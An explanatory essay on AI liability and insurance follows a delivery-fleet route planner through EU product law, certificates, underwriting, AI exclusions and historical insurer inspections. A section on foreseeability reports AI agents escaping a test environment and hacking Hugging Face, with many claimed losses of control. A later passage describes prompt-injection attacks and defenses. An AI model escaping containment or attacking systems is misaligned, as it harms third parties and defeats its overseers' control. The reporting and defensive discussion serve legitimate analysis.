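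Ans Rana's 2021 suit against Amazon in Georgia is closer to the parcel company's situation. A delivery contractor's van hit the car in which Rana was a passenger, and the suit cited the apps Amazon uses to direct and monitor its contractors' drivers. The software mattered mainly as evidence that Amazon controlled the driver and should be liable for the crash, which is a different argument from comparing Amazon's planner with a milder one. The 1993 Domino's verdict is still a better precedent for blaming a deadline, even though people set that deadline, not an algorithm.

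### What the vendor leaves with the customer

Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months and exclude indirect losses. Suppose the parcel company pays $500,000 a year for its planner. The aggressive version causes about $1.8 million more in crashes each year than the cautious one. Even if the vendor accepted the blame for all the extra crashes, the cap would limit its payment to little more than a quarter of that amount.

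The vendor wins customers by helping them deliver more parcels per hour and pays for very few of the crashes, so it has a strong incentive to build an aggressive optimizer. The company pays for the crashes but may not know how aggressive the optimizer is. It could insist on a higher cap on the vendor's liability or a cautious setting when it signs the contract, but a small fleet has little bargaining power.

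According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes the client bear its AI agent's losses. Ball would like AI systems to negotiate contracts in which AI companies take on more of the risk when a use is safe and less when it is dangerous, and notes that cloud providers already cover some losses from low-risk uses. In exchange, the AI companies would be shielded from tort claims. That might suit the vendor and its business customer, but an injured bystander never signed the contract, so the scheme depends on lawmakers requiring these contracts to compensate bystanders.

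### The European Union's new product rules

European law will soon be much stricter on vendors. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. A planner already in use before then stays under the old rules, so the effect on existing fleets will be gradual.

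Only natural persons can claim under the directive, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, which could matter for software that sets the pace of work. It also covers the loss of private data and damage to property, unless the owner used the property exclusively for business. A shop cannot use the directive to recover lost sales.

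A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer. So if the parcel company wrote its own planner, it is strictly liable when a defect in the planner injures someone. If it licensed the planner, the vendor is liable instead, unless the company has substantially modified the software. Changing a vendor-supplied setting probably wouldn't count, because a substantial modification generally has to be one that the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee. The European Union also bars manufacturers from limiting their liability to the injured person by contract, but a twelve-month cap can still limit what the vendor owes the parcel company.

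A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The existence of a better product doesn't prove a defect by itself, so the victim can't win just by showing that a less aggressive planner was on sale. But the vendor can't reduce what it owes by blaming the driver for speeding, because another party's contribution doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

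The rules on proof may matter most. Once a victim has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the defect is established and the injury is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court also presumes the causal link. An example would be a crash in which the driver was speeding and the schedule required speeding. This partly solves the 25 percent problem, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption and could try to use that same figure to do so.

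In some countries, manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An optimizer's vendor might find this difficult, since researchers have known for years that optimizers exploit gaps in their objectives, and a simulation might have exposed the particular gap. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith's survey of the 27 member states, reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defense, while Germany keeps it for most products.

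Member states have until 9 December to bring matching laws into force, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no publicly known progress. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirms that Germany passed its law that week. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though judges have to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

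A company that licenses its planner falls largely outside these rules. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped in such cases by making fault and cause easier to prove in negligence claims involving AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while a leading center-right member considers the existing AI Act sufficient. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps with one of the Socialists, Brando Benifei, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI system. The parcel company, its vendor and its delivery contractors would be a simple example.

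### Is an AI system's misbehavior foreseeable?

A California lawsuit may soon test how courts treat harm that a company's AI caused without instructions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

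The state relies largely on what OpenAI itself did and knew. It alleges that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, broke its internal policies and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The same approach would work against a parcel company that had many speeding tickets, complaints from drivers and a policy on breaks that its planner did not follow.

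Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it is a weak answer on foreseeability, since a company should expect a problem that its whole industry has identified.

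The case won't settle the law of negligence, because California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. But a state can bring those claims over a danger to the public without finding a victim and tracing that person's injury to the defendant, which is an advantage over ordinary tort suits. California also wants OpenAI to surrender the profits from its allegedly risky practices. A similar order against the parcel company could take away the extra profit from the aggressive planner, which is the performance gap, even if nobody could show which crashes the planner had caused.

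### What a certificate is worth in court

A certificate showing that a company's system has been verified normally doesn't settle whether the company was negligent. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety standard as evidence of care, but a jury may still decide that the standard was too low. Under the EU directive, a product that violates a mandatory safety requirement is presumed defective, but meeting the requirement creates no equivalent presumption of safety.

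A certificate can even hurt the company in court. Suppose the certificate guarantees that fewer than one shift in 10,000 requires speeding. With 1,230 vans on the road about 310 days a year, the company runs roughly 380,000 shifts a year, so the guarantee allows up to 38 in which a driver has to speed. If one of them ends in a crash, the victim's lawyer can show that the company accepted the risk in writing. The company would answer that no planner can rule out speeding altogether and that its old planner required it far more often. That is a good answer, but the company would need data on the old planner to support it.

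Some legislators want certificates to carry more legal weight. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes *independent verification organizations*, private bodies that a government licenses to certify AI developers. In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five of them. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not shield them completely. California's SB 813 would have let certified developers earn a shield against tort claims, but it failed this session. These plans mainly concern AI developers, so in the van example a certificate would help the vendor more than the parcel company.

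Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers. A certifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop around for a lenient one, much as banks did with credit-rating agencies before 2008. Supporters of the model reply that the government can revoke a lenient certifier's license. According to Weil, the government would need expertise to do that well, and private certifiers were proposed because it lacks that expertise. Weil would rather have insurers judge the risk, because they lose money if they get it wrong.

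The objection is much stronger against California's bill than against Connecticut's pilot. Under California's full shield, one lenient certificate could defeat every claim. Weil argues that developers would then do only what earns the shield and ignore other ways of reducing risk. The certificate would have become a proxy objective. If the certificate only helps the developer's defense, as in Connecticut, the victim's lawyer can presumably still ask who paid for it and what it left out.

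### Records of the safer plan

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to reconstruct what the company could have done differently. If the company used an optimizer, its logs may already contain that evidence, including the plans considered, their scores and the setting somebody chose. A company that maps its safety trade-off, as Bilato and colleagues did with 20 different safety weights, ends up with a table of both sides of Hand's formula, the burden of each step of caution and the number of crashes it would have prevented.

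Companies' internal documents have hurt them in court before. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) arose from a fire in a Ford Pinto after another car hit it from behind. The victims showed that Ford's crash tests had revealed the weak fuel system and that Ford had produced the car without fixing it, although fixes would have cost only a few dollars per car. A California appeals court upheld both compensation and punitive damages. In experiments Kip Viscusi published in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), mock jurors tended to punish companies more harshly if the companies had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save.

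So a company's lawyers might advise it never to run the comparison. That would be perverse, because the company needs the comparison to learn how to move a third of the way toward caution at little cost. The advice is also risky, because a court can ask what a reasonable company would have discovered, and the vendor may hold the data anyway. In Europe, Reed Smith advises companies to find out now where they keep their design and testing records, and warns that many member states don't protect in-house lawyers' advice from disclosure.

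American evidence rules remove one reason for keeping an aggressive setting. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a victim can't prove that a company was negligent by pointing to safety measures it took after the accident. The parcel company can make its planner less aggressive the morning after a crash without conceding negligence in that case. If it then restores the aggressive setting and another van hits someone, the second victim can use the earlier change as evidence that the company knew how to run a safer schedule.

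## How underwriters reward, restrict or refuse AI systems

An insurer's *underwriter* decides whether to insure a company, on what terms and at what price, before anyone knows which vans will crash or what a jury will make of the planner's logs. A cautious planner could get its owner a lower premium, or cover that a company with a reckless planner can't get. For now, the owner probably benefits very little until the number of crashes falls, because underwriters rarely ask how a planner chooses its plans.

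### From application to renewal

Suppose the parcel company with 1,230 vans wants a new policy. Its broker sends the underwriter an application that lists the vans, where they drive, the drivers' records and the claims from the past few years. If the company uses AI, the underwriter may have more questions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking whether the system only suggests actions or carries them out, how closely people oversee it, how open-ended its task is, and whether the person in charge of AI risk can explain its main safeguards. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that sells AI insurance and stands to profit if the market develops as the report proposes. The co-authors include people from insurers, AI labs and universities, who don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

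A 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market found that insurers collect little data on AI use during underwriting, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. One exception is the insurer Beazley, whose underwriters now ask about AI governance as a condition of cover.

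The insurer may also inspect the company before quoting. For a van fleet, it looks at maintenance records and perhaps tracker data. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues recommend performance evaluations, which measure how often a system fails under normal conditions, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it fail as badly as possible. An underwriter can use the evaluations to estimate how likely a loss is, and the red teaming to estimate how large it could be.

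Both kinds of test would work on the parcel company's planner. A tester could give it last year's orders and count the shifts that a driver could finish only by speeding, then repeat the test for the week before Christmas with a fifth of the drivers off sick. The results would probably distinguish the aggressive planner from the cautious one within days, whereas the claims record might take a year or more.

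The price starts from a *base rate*, the average cost of insuring similar fleets. At $6,500 a van, the parcel company's base premium is $8 million. The underwriter then adds surcharges or credits for features the average doesn't reflect, such as driver training or collision warning. US states often cap the total adjustment, commonly at around 25 percent. The company needs about 26 percent off to break even on full caution, so a 25 percent cap would make the credit too small. Credits for cameras and training would also count toward the cap.

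Suppose the underwriter agrees to a 15 percent credit for the cautious planner and leaves the deductible at $5,000. The company could still take the credit and then make the planner less cautious again in the busy weeks before Christmas. The underwriter can therefore add a policy condition, for example that the company must keep the cautious setting and save logs as proof. Trout and colleagues note that a lapsed security certificate can already give cyber insurers grounds to dispute a claim. The threat of a disputed claim is weaker for vans, because where motor insurance is compulsory, the insurer often has to pay the victim anyway and then try to recover the money from the company.

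The last part of the policy lists the *exclusions*, the kinds of loss the insurer won't pay for. A year later, the underwriter repeats the process with an updated claims record. By then, software updates may have changed the planner several times, which is why Trout and colleagues want insurers to rerun technical tests as often as every quarter.

### How much a good record is worth

Underwriters also adjust the premium for a company's own past losses, a practice called experience rating. They give those losses a weight *Z*, known as credibility, and the base premium gets the remaining weight:

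premium = *Z* × (premium implied by the company's own losses) + (1 − *Z*) × (base premium)

*Z* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the amount of experience, which for a fleet could be the number of crashes the insurer would expect over the past three years. The constant *k* is the amount of experience at which the company's own record gets half the weight. It is large when luck causes most of the variation in losses, and small when fleets differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

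Suppose *k* is 250 crashes, and three fleets have each used the cautious planner for three years. Each fleet has had a quarter fewer crashes than similar fleets, and all three have the same performance gap per van.

| Vans | Crashes expected in three years | *Z* | Premium reduction | Yearly saving | Yearly performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.3% | $100 | $11,000 |
| 200 | 120 | 0.32 | 8% | $105,000 | $440,000 |
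| 1,230 | 738 | 0.75 | 19% | $1.5 million | $2.7 million |

Even three years without a crash would save the smallest fleet only about $400 a year, because a fleet expected to have three crashes could easily have none by luck.

The largest fleet does much better, but its premium doesn't fall in the first year. It falls by about 6 percent in the second year and 12 percent in the third, as safer years replace the old ones in its record. Over those three years, caution costs the company $8.1 million and saves it about $3.3 million, including the reduction in retained losses. From the fourth year on, the company is still $0.6 million a year worse off.

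A big advantage of experience rating is that the underwriter doesn't need to understand the planner. If crashes fall, the premium falls too, whatever the reason. But a small fleet, or a company guarding against a rare harm that nobody in its industry has suffered yet, can earn a discount only through credits for design.

Insurers have long given credits of this kind in other fields. Trout and colleagues describe a schedule that scores American communities out of 105.5 points on their fire brigades' equipment, training and water supply. Property insurers charge less where the score is good, so a town's good hydrants can lower the premium on a building that has never burned.

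According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers take up to 25 percent off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40 percent depending on what safety engineers report. These are maximums, and the report uses them to argue that AI insurers should do the same. Sellers of certificates and monitoring software also have an obvious reason to promise lower premiums. A buyer should treat such a promise as marketing until an insurer puts the discount in a quote. (In the United States, insurers generally have to file the rating plans for their standard policies with state regulators, so an established credit should leave a public record.)

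In *The New Frontier*, Schneider and Szpruch propose a system in which companies pay lower premiums if they can show good governance, testing and monitoring, while companies with opaque or unaudited AI pay prohibitive premiums or get no cover. They say the market will need this system, but don't cite an insurer that uses it.

One obstacle to rewarding cautious AI is that insurers' records don't show which losses AI caused. Chubb, a large insurer, expects many AI incidents to look like familiar claims, such as fraud or bodily injury. If an AI planner sets a tight schedule that leads to a crash, the claims department records a crash. Unless it also records which planner the company was using, the underwriter can't later work out how much a cautious planner should lower the premium.

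### When insurance is a condition of doing business

A company that can't get insurance may lose far more than a premium would have cost. CSIS points out that businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant cover. Banks usually want insurance on the vans they finance, and Trout and colleagues note that financiers won't lease aircraft to an airline without it. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut Iran's oil exports partly by denying tankers liability insurance, which nearly all major oil ports required.

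Suppose every insurer would cover the parcel company only if it used the cautious planner, and none offered a discount for doing so. The planner would then cost the company $2.1 million a year, which is the performance gap minus the reduction in retained losses. But the company earns $8 million a year, a 5 percent margin on $160 million of revenue, and all of that depends on having insurance. It would therefore accept the $2.1 million loss, even though it rejected the planner when a 15 percent discount would have left it only $0.9 million a year worse off.

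At a 1 percent margin, the company would earn only $1.6 million, and the same condition would wipe out its profit. The company might still survive if its competitors faced the condition too, because they could all raise their prices. A discount offered to one company doesn't allow them all to do that.

The wholesaler's $0.4 million premium is too small for any discount to matter, but access to insurance could still influence it. If its customers insisted on proof of insurance, an insurer could in principle demand a cautious stock optimizer that cost several times the premium. But the insurer has no reason to do so, since bad stock orders rarely lead to claims on its policy.

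Such a condition works only if the company can't get the same cover elsewhere. If another insurer doesn't require the cautious planner, the company will go there, especially when insurers are competing hard for customers. Trout and colleagues hope that a common standard would set a minimum that every underwriter requires. A minimum gives the company no reason to do more than it has to, but a discount that rises with caution does.

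Customers may be starting to ask their suppliers for AI-specific cover. Armilla, which sells this cover and so has an interest in promoting it, says that Fortune 1000 companies now make it a standard condition of procurement contracts. A 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, provides better evidence. More than 90 percent wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. However, a survey can't show how many would actually pay, or how many would drop a supplier without such a policy.

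### The new exclusions

Customers are asking for more AI cover, but many insurers are preparing to offer less. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk subsidiary, drafts the standard wording that many American insurers use. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add its three generative-AI exclusions to *general liability* policies, which pay when a business injures outsiders or damages their property. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports Verisk's summary of them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and finished work.

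The optional forms define generative AI broadly. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the term includes any machine-learning model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". A language model that dispatches vans clearly meets this definition, but a conventional optimizer that searches for short routes by fixed rules probably doesn't. A planner that learned from drivers' past routes is harder to classify, because a court might count a route as a response.

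ISO's new forms would change little about the parcel company's cover for vehicle crashes. Standard general liability policies already exclude most crashes involving a company's own vehicles. Those fall under its motor policy, which the forms don't change. The forms are more likely to affect cover for warehouse accidents, for example if an AI system sent a forklift down an aisle where a visitor was standing.

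Where an insurer hasn't added such a form, general and product liability policies still usually pay for bodily injury and damage to tangible property caused by an AI defect, according to CSIS. Other losses are much harder to insure. CSIS reproduces a Geneva Association table that matches 14 AI risks with eight common types of policy. Of the 112 combinations, 13 offer cover, nine offer limited cover and 90 offer none. Some insurers also set *sub-limits*, which cap payments for AI losses at a small fraction of the policy's overall limit.

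CSIS cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG, which filed for one, says it has no current plans to use it.

The use of AI exclusions is growing from a low base. In July, a lawyer told Jergler that nobody might know how common the exclusions were until companies renewed their policies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 generative-AI exclusion records in force in August. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that ISO's exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies by September. Those policies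 are probably still a small share of the American market.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. CSIS quotes one from W.R. Berkley that bars cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If the parcel company's motor policy had this wording, a cyclist's lawyer could put the insurance money at risk simply by blaming the planner. Lawyers generally want a defendant who can pay, so they would have a reason to blame only the driver. A court would then be less likely to examine how the company planned its routes.

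CSIS reports that on 10 July ISO confirmed it was drafting further exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions themselves. These could affect operations more than the first set did, because a system that dispatches vans or moves stock without approval may count as an agent even if it creates no content in the ordinary sense. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, CEO of the insurance broker Marsh, as warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh has a commercial interest, since brokers earn their living by arranging cover, but the warning seems right for anyone trying to work out whether a route counts as a "response" under an exclusion.

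These exclusions apply equally to cautious and aggressive systems. A company whose language model dispatches vans with generous deadlines loses the same cover as one whose model rushes every driver. The exclusions therefore give companies a reason to avoid generative AI, but don't reward them for using it carefully.

Exclusions do encourage caution in one indirect way. If an insurer stopped paying for crashes that involved the planner, the parcel company would save the full $30,000 each time it prevented one, rather than just the $5,000 deductible. Refusing cover therefore removes the moral hazard that insurance created. This helps only if the company can afford to pay for the crashes it does cause; otherwise the victims bear the loss.

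### Policies written for AI

A few insurers instead sell policies specifically for AI. The oldest is aiSure, which the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a threshold for a measure of performance, such as an error rate, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse, even if nobody has sued. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a carmaker that uses AI for final quality control and wants protection in case the error rate rises too high. In Munich Re's case study of a mortgage bank, the insurer pays when the AI overvalues a house in a way that a human valuer would not have.

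Before offering a price, Munich Re examines how the customer built the model and looks for weaknesses such as unrepresentative training data. It then estimates from past results how often the model will underperform. Munich Re bases the premium on how good the model is and how stable its performance is. The Royal Gazette reports that the Bermudian insurer Mosaic has partnered with aiSure to offer up to €15 million of cover on similar terms.

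This is the closest thing on the market to a premium that depends on how an AI system behaves, but it could reward the wrong behavior. Suppose the parcel company's vendor guarantees a certain number of parcels per hour and insures the guarantee. The insurer pays when the planner delivers too few, so it would charge less to insure an aggressive planner than a mild optimizer. If the guarantee instead covered the share of shifts that drivers could finish without speeding, the mild optimizer would get the lower premium. Which planner gets the lower premium depends on the measure in the contract, and that measure can be as poor a proxy as the planner's own objective.

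Munich Re says on its *aiSure* page that the product suits frequent, small losses, unlike policies that protect against catastrophe. A planner's late deliveries fit that description much better than a fatal crash does.

Armilla's policy works more like ordinary liability insurance. It covers claims over AI errors, including false information and failures by autonomous agents, and Armilla (2026) announced a limit of $25 million per organization. Armilla sells the policy on behalf of Lloyd's underwriters, including Chaucer. Chaucer also offers a package that specifies in advance how cyber and AI cover will split a loss. Insurance agents who sell on behalf of insurers usually earn commission, while the insurers bear most of the losses. Weil's argument that insurers judge risk well because they pay for their mistakes may therefore apply less strongly to the agent that assesses the customer.

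AIUC writes cover of up to $50 million per customer and maintains AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. To earn the certificate, a company must install particular safeguards, such as filters that check answers against sources if an agent might give customers false information. It must also reach set scores in tests by outside evaluators. The company repeats these tests every quarter, and AIUC revises the standard on the same schedule.

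Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other AI standards and find that it is the only one that requires minimum test scores. Trout and two of the colleagues work for AIUC. They disclose this conflict, say that they applied the same criteria to all four standards, and list the disadvantages of AIUC-1, such as its rigidity and the burden it places on companies. The comparison is also based on published requirements, so it can't show that certified agents cause fewer losses.

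The parcel company could get an AIUC-1 certificate only if its planner used a language model, because the standard is for systems that do. Even then, the standard's controls concern security, reliability and safety in general, and an agent could satisfy them while maximizing parcels per hour.

### Working out a price from an agent's logs

An underwriter could price a system's behavior more directly by starting from its logs. Xu and colleagues, whose rule for when to block an agent's action came up earlier, have also worked out how to turn such logs into an expected loss. They calculate a separate price for each task and customer, because a command that is harmless in a test environment may be ruinous in a bank's database.

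First, a program sorts the agent's actions into types such as reading, writing, sending messages and deleting. It then gives each action a risk score:

*r* = *α* × *W*

Here *α* is how irreversible the action is, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for deleting something permanently. *W* is a weighted sum of how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it acted, and how clearly the logs would link a loss to it. Because *α* and *W* are multiplied, an action that changes nothing scores zero, however uncertain the agent was.

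The score for the whole task, *R*, is 60 percent of the average action score plus 40 percent of the average among the riskiest actions, so that a single dangerous step can't disappear among dozens of safe ones. A standard S-shaped curve converts *R* into a probability of failure, *p*. The expected claim is then

*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × (average loss between the deductible and the limit)

where *v* reduces the claim if it is unclear that the agent caused the loss, and *ρ* is the share that the customer agrees to bear.

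In one worked example, a coding agent must fix how a program reads dates and then convert a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions only read or test, and score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081, and converting the database without a trial run scores 0.621. These scores give an *R* of 0.290 and a 22 percent chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Xu and colleagues then add a small loading, a charge for the worst outcomes and a $50 fee, for a premium of $12,324.

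Few customers would pay that much to insure a single job, but they could make the job safer. In the scoring table, a database change that the customer can undo has an *α* of 0.2, compared with the 0.9 used here. Using 0.2 in the same formulas lowers the chance of failure to about 7 percent and the expected loss to about $2,000. The lower price is a credit for design, since the agent has not yet built up any record.

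Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. A single price for all customers of a product missed the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, while prices based on logs missed by $569. Customers with little to lose overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task under the single price, so many of them would stop buying, a problem called adverse selection. The test was biased toward log-based pricing, however, because the simulation generated each agent's actions from the same hidden failure rate that determined its losses, which ensured that the logs would be informative.

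The method performed much less well on real logs. On 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents, it gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A neural network reached 68 percent, but an underwriter would struggle to explain its scores to a customer.

The method did better at deciding when to step in. In the test on 1,000 recorded runs mentioned earlier, it intervened in 18.8 percent of tasks, and losses in the worst 5 percent of cases averaged $3,069. A simple rule against dangerous tools intervened more often, in 25.7 percent of tasks, but losses in its worst 5 percent of cases averaged $5,018. Better pricing alone didn't reduce these losses, since a premium only changes who pays for them.

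The dollar values behind these results come from public incidents. An expert who checked 300 suggested labels accepted 295 without changes, but checking labels is easier than producing them independently. Xu and colleagues say the results are useful for comparing policies but shouldn't serve as final insurance rates.

They also limit the method to agents with a fixed kind of task, restricted permissions and many comparable logs. A route planner meets these requirements better than most AI agents because it does the same job every night and records every shift. Instead of scoring database commands, an insurer could score the speed each driver would need to finish on time. But the price would still depend only on the plan. A plan with an unnoticed flaw would get the same score whether the planner drew it at random from the top 100 or selected it as the best of ten million, even though the second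 approach is more likely to pick a plan with such a flaw.

### No price yet on how hard a system optimizes

No insurer appears to set premiums by how hard a system optimizes, or to advertise a credit for a formal proof. The closest proposal comes from Trout and colleagues and concerns *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in the text an AI agent reads. Some defenses screen for suspicious text, but an inventive attacker can get past them. Others, such as a design called CaMeL, separate the agent's instructions from the data it handles, which guarantees that certain attacks will fail. Trout and colleagues urge underwriters to charge lower premiums for systems with such guarantees. They consider these controls sensible in high-risk sectors like finance but say they may be excessive elsewhere.

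The proposed pricing formula allows for this kind of credit. It multiplies the expected loss by factors for the system's design, its sector and the chance that one fault affects many customers at once. For full caution to be financially worthwhile for the parcel company, the design factor would have to be about 0.74. An underwriter would want evidence before agreeing to that figure, and the claims records of other fleets don't provide any.

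The company could produce some evidence by running the cautious planner on a random half of its vans for a year. If the planner works as well as expected, those vans would have about 92 crashes and the others about 123. Chance alone would typically move the difference by about 15 in either direction, so a gap of 31 would be reasonably persuasive. The trial would cost roughly half the yearly performance gap, or $1.35 million, and a competitor could show the results to its own insurer for free. An insurer or trade association that covers many fleets would have more reason to pay for it.

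## Insurers as safety inspectors of boilers, mills and nuclear plants

Insurers of steam boilers, cotton mills and nuclear plants have all hired engineers to work out why accidents happened, and often made customers act on the findings to keep their cover. Safety improved in all three industries, but lower premiums probably explain only a small part of that. The insurers achieved more by inspecting and by refusing cover, and regulators and better engineering also helped.

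### Steam boilers

A boiler explodes when the steam pressure exceeds what its metal can hold, either because the operator raises the pressure or because corrosion or overheating weakens the plates. In the 1850s a boiler blew up in the United States almost every four days, according to Munich Re's company history, *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. An explosion on the Mississippi steamer Sultana killed more than 1,800 people in 1865. Most people attributed such disasters to God, and factory owners expected to lose a worker or two.

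Members of a discussion club in Hartford, Connecticut, thought inspections could make boilers safer. According to Munich Re, they also thought insurance would guarantee the quality of the inspections, since a careless inspector's employer would have to pay if the boiler exploded. In 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold inspection and insurance together. Fitch's 1916 paper, *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, describes an association in Manchester, England, that formed in 1855 to improve boiler inspection but paid nothing when a boiler exploded. Another company added insurance to inspection four years later.

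In 1915, Hartford's inspectors found 178,992 defects and judged 22,077 of them dangerous. Most were ordinary problems such as scale, corrosion and leaking tubes, but 1,489 were overloaded safety valves. A safety valve lets steam out when the pressure gets too high, and an operator who overloads it can run the boiler harder than its makers intended.

Owners had to keep to the pressure that the insurer allowed, pay for repairs, and shut boilers down for internal inspections. A lower pressure generally meant less power from the same boiler, but in Hartford's early years it also meant a lower premium. A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 a year at 80 pounds of pressure and up to $60 at higher pressures. This is an early precedent for charging less for mild optimization, but it saved that plant at most $20 a year, and a factory that could use the extra steam would gladly have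 given that up. By the early 1880s, pressure no longer had much effect on the premium.

Most owners had a good reason to listen to the inspector, even if their premium didn't depend on it, because an explosion could cost them far more than their insurance covered. Until shortly before 1916, insurers considered about $5,000 of cover per boiler normal. In 1909, three boilers exploded in Milwaukee, causing a loss of about $125,000. An owner with normal cover would have had to bear about $110,000 of that.

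Boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspections. Fitch argues that this paid off, because an insurer that cut back on inspections risked a much larger rise in claims. Figures that would prove this are scarce. Hartford reported in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* (April 1869) slight damage to one of the 2,500 boilers in its care that month. At that rate, about one boiler in 200 would have an accident each year. But the figure covers a single month and comes from the insurer itself, and comparing it with uninsured boilers would require knowing how many of those were in use. Owners who paid for inspections were probably also more careful to begin with.

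The history of locomotive boilers suggests that inspection can work without insurance. Most railroads didn't insure these boilers, which exploded unusually often. The federal government then began to regulate their design, construction and inspection, and Fitch reports that explosions dropped noticeably within a few years. Massachusetts had introduced its own boiler rules in 1907, two years after an explosion and fire in Brockton killed 58 people, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915.

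In Germany, boiler inspection and insurance soon became separate businesses. Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, considers that system a success. He notes that boiler pressures have risen from about 10 bar on the Sultana to nearly 300 bar in modern plants, while the safety record eventually became excellent. Regular inspection probably saved many lives, but the inspectors didn't have to work for an insurer. Better steel and designs also let owners raise the pressure safely, so no one had to pay for the performance lost by keeping it low.

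### Cotton mills and sprinklers

Early cotton mills burned easily because they were full of lint, oily machinery and lamps. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had installed fire doors and other safeguards. The insurer refused. According to the Hagley museum, rates were going up for every mill that year regardless of its record.

Allen was in the same position as a careful delivery fleet that pays the same premium as a reckless one. He responded by founding a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders. It accepted only well-protected mills and returned any premiums left over at the end of the policy term, according to *Our history*, published by FM, the mutuals' modern successor.

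*The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900) describes in detail what the New England factory mutuals did next. Atkinson was president of one of them, the Boston Manufacturers Mutual, so he had reason to praise the system. As he understood it, the mutuals originally charged three-quarters as much as *stock companies*, which belong to shareholders. If a mill insured for $100,000 paid a mutual 1.5 percent of that value a year, a stock company would have charged it 2 percent, so the owner saved $500 a year, plus any refund.

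For decades, the mutuals' own officers inspected each mill about once a year. When Atkinson took over in 1878, he introduced quarterly inspections, compared the losses of different kinds of mill and canceled policies on mills that couldn't meet the standard. New members more than made up for the cancellations, and the amount his company insured rose from $43 million to $44.5 million within a year.

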